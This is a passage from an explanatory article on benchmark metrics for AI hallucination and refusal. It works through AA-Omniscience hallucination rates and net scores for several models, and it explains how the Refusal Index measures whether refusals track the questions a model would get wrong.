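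hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 86% of those, or about 37% of all the questions. The April 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results lists a net score of 20, which confirms this, since 57% correct minus 37% wrong is 20.

Some readers mistake the rate for a share of all questions. GPT-5.5 produced about 0.65 false answers for every correct one (37 divided by 57), but Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* claims 1.51, which is 86 divided by 57.

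The hallucination rate and the net score together determine a model's accuracy and its share of wrong answers. The next table shows both for GPT-5.5 and two competitors from April 2026. The competitors' figures in the last three columns are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Net score | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers fully right or wrong |
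|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 20 | 57% | 37% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 50% | 33 | 55% | 22% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 26 | 46% | 20% | 30% |

GPT-5.5 does worst on every measure of error, so the criticism of it holds. But the comparison between Gemini and Claude depends on the denominator. Gemini's hallucination rate was 14 percentage points higher than Claude's, although Gemini answered only about 2% more of the questions wrongly and about 9% more correctly. A user who asked both models the same questions would hardly notice the difference in errors.

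#### A rate that can rise when a model learns

The AA-Omniscience rate is a reasonable measure of a model's tendency to guess, but a poor measure of how many falsehoods a user will see, because that number also depends on how much the model knows.

Suppose model B learns the answers to 20 of the 40 questions it used to refuse. It now gives 65 correct answers, 15 wrong ones and 20 refusals. The number of wrong answers hasn't changed, but its hallucination rate rises from 27% to 43% because the denominator includes fewer refusals.

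Conversely, a model that knows little can get a low hallucination rate. In the original study, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, which means it answered about 22% of all the questions wrongly, more than it answered correctly. In an August 2026 edition of the results, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. It must have refused, or answered only in part, about 99% of the questions it didn't get right.

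#### The newest results

In October 2026 the company released a new version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that it has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* keeps the same definition of the hallucination rate and lists these leaders:

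- Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%.
- Claude Opus 5.5 is second, with a net score of 48.
- Claude Fable 5.1 is third, with a net score of 46, and has the highest accuracy, 68%.

Judging from its accuracy and net score, Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to the rest. About 93% of its definite answers were right, so it would score above zero even with a penalty of 9. None of the models that Wei and colleagues tested on SimpleQA in 2024 came near 93%, although the questions are different.

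Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%) but isn't among the top three on net score, so it answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly. The low rate is impressive, and the model may know a great deal, but the rate is low partly because Argon answered fewer questions than Carbon.

These results also weaken an old complaint about the net score, that a model could rank highly by refusing every question. In the original study, such a model would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models tested. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that a later version could deduct half a point for an error. No model they tested came close to refusing everything, as each attempted at least 42% of the questions. The leading models now score around 50, so a score of 0 would no longer rank near the top.

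The problem partly returns when Artificial Analysis adds the results to its Intelligence Index. The index uses accuracy, with a weight of 10%, and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate), with a weight of 5%, instead of the net score. With these weights, B would contribute 8.1 points, C 6.9 and A 5.0. A model that refused every question would match A's 5.0 points, because it would have a perfect non-hallucination rate.

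### Why none of these scores shows false refusals

All eight scores use only the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, and no formula can separate false refusals from justified ones using those totals.

If B had to answer the 40 questions it refused, it might get 5 right or 30 right, and its eight scores are the same either way. With 5 right, it is a cautious model that mostly recognises what it doesn't know, but with 30 right, it is withholding two-fifths of the correct answers it could give.

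Penalising errors doesn't distinguish false refusals from ignorance, because a refusal loses the same point whether or not the model could have answered correctly. Accuracy among attempts doesn't reveal false refusals either, because a model can raise it by answering only the easiest questions and refusing many others it could have answered correctly.

### The Refusal Index

The Refusal Index, which Pan and colleagues proposed in October 2025, is Spearman's rank correlation, across questions, between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting that question wrong. An index of 1 means that the model becomes more likely to refuse as questions become harder for it, and 0 means that its refusals are unrelated to difficulty. A negative index means that it tends to refuse the easier questions.

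Measuring these probabilities directly would take many replies to every question. Wei and colleagues, for example, asked each question 100 times when they compared how often a model repeated an answer with how often it was right. The Refusal Index needs only the two passes described earlier, the second of which makes the model answer the questions it refused. The tester then calculates the index in three steps:

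1. The tester counts four groups of questions: refused and wrong when forced, refused and right when forced, answered wrongly, and answered correctly.
2. A statistical model, the Gaussian copula, places each question on two bell-shaped scales, one for the tendency to refuse and one for the tendency to err. Questions above a cutoff on the first scale are refusals, and those above a cutoff on the second are errors. Software finds the correlation between the scales, ρ, that best reproduces the four counts.
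3. The index is (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2), which converts ρ into a rank correlation.

Applied to B, the method separates cases that the other scores treat as identical.

| B's forced answers to the 40 refused questions | False refusals | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|
| 5 right, 35 wrong | 5 | 0.82 |
| 20 right, 20 wrong | 20 | 0.39 |
| 30 right, 10 wrong | 30 | 0 |

The index is 0 in the last row because B would get 75% of the refused questions right, the same as its accuracy on the questions it answered, so its refusals were no better than random at singling out questions it would get wrong.

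#### What the index found

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025 on five datasets. They report that the index agreed well with established measures of calibration, and that high accuracy didn't guarantee reliable refusals. A model's family predicted its index better than its size did. Models were also worse at choosing which questions to refuse when the prompt included a text without the right answer.

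Their main claim is that the index stays stable when a prompt makes a model more or less cautious. They gave five models different instructions on SimpleQA and compared the runs with the most and fewest refusals. On a normalised scale, the index changed by an average of 0.07, compared with −0.54 for the F-score.

That average makes the index look steadier than it was, because rises and falls cancelled out. When direction is ignored, the index changed by about 0.18 on average, still much less than the F-score (0.54) or accuracy among attempts (0.49). But the results varied by model. The index rose by 0.42 for Gemma-3-12B, and for one of the Qwen models it changed more than accuracy among attempts did (0.19 compared with 0.12).

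#### What the index assumes

The four counts can't show whether the two scales are bell-shaped, as the statistical model assumes. The counts are shares that add up to 100%, so only three can vary freely, and the statistical model has three adjustable numbers (two cutoffs and a correlation). It can therefore match almost any set of counts, even if its assumptions about the questions are wrong. Comparing results across prompts is a better test, because a correct statistical model should give the same index at every refusal rate. The index changed a lot for Gemma-3-12B, which is a reason for some doubt about the statistical model.

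The formal definition also differs slightly from the estimate. The definition counts a refusal as an incorrect output, so a model that refuses a question more often would automatically "err" on it more often, which would link the two probabilities. The estimate avoids this by using the forced answers. This makes it more useful, but it then depends on the forced answer being the one the model would otherwise have given.

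Chance also affects the estimate. If a model refuses a question half the time, a single reply can't show that rate, because it is either a refusal or an answer. This randomness weakens the measured connection between refusals and errors, so the index probably understates how well the underlying probabilities match.

Finally, the index measures how well a model chooses which questions to refuse, but does not measure whether it refuses too many. Suppose that A, B and C were the same model with increasingly cautious prompts, and that it would get 50 of the 100 questions right if it had to answer them all. A would have no index, because it never refuses. B's index would be 0.82 and C's 0.72, a fairly small difference, even though B would have made 5 false refusals and C 30. A tester who calculates the index already has the forced answers from the second pass, and can use them to report the number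 of false refusals without running more tests.
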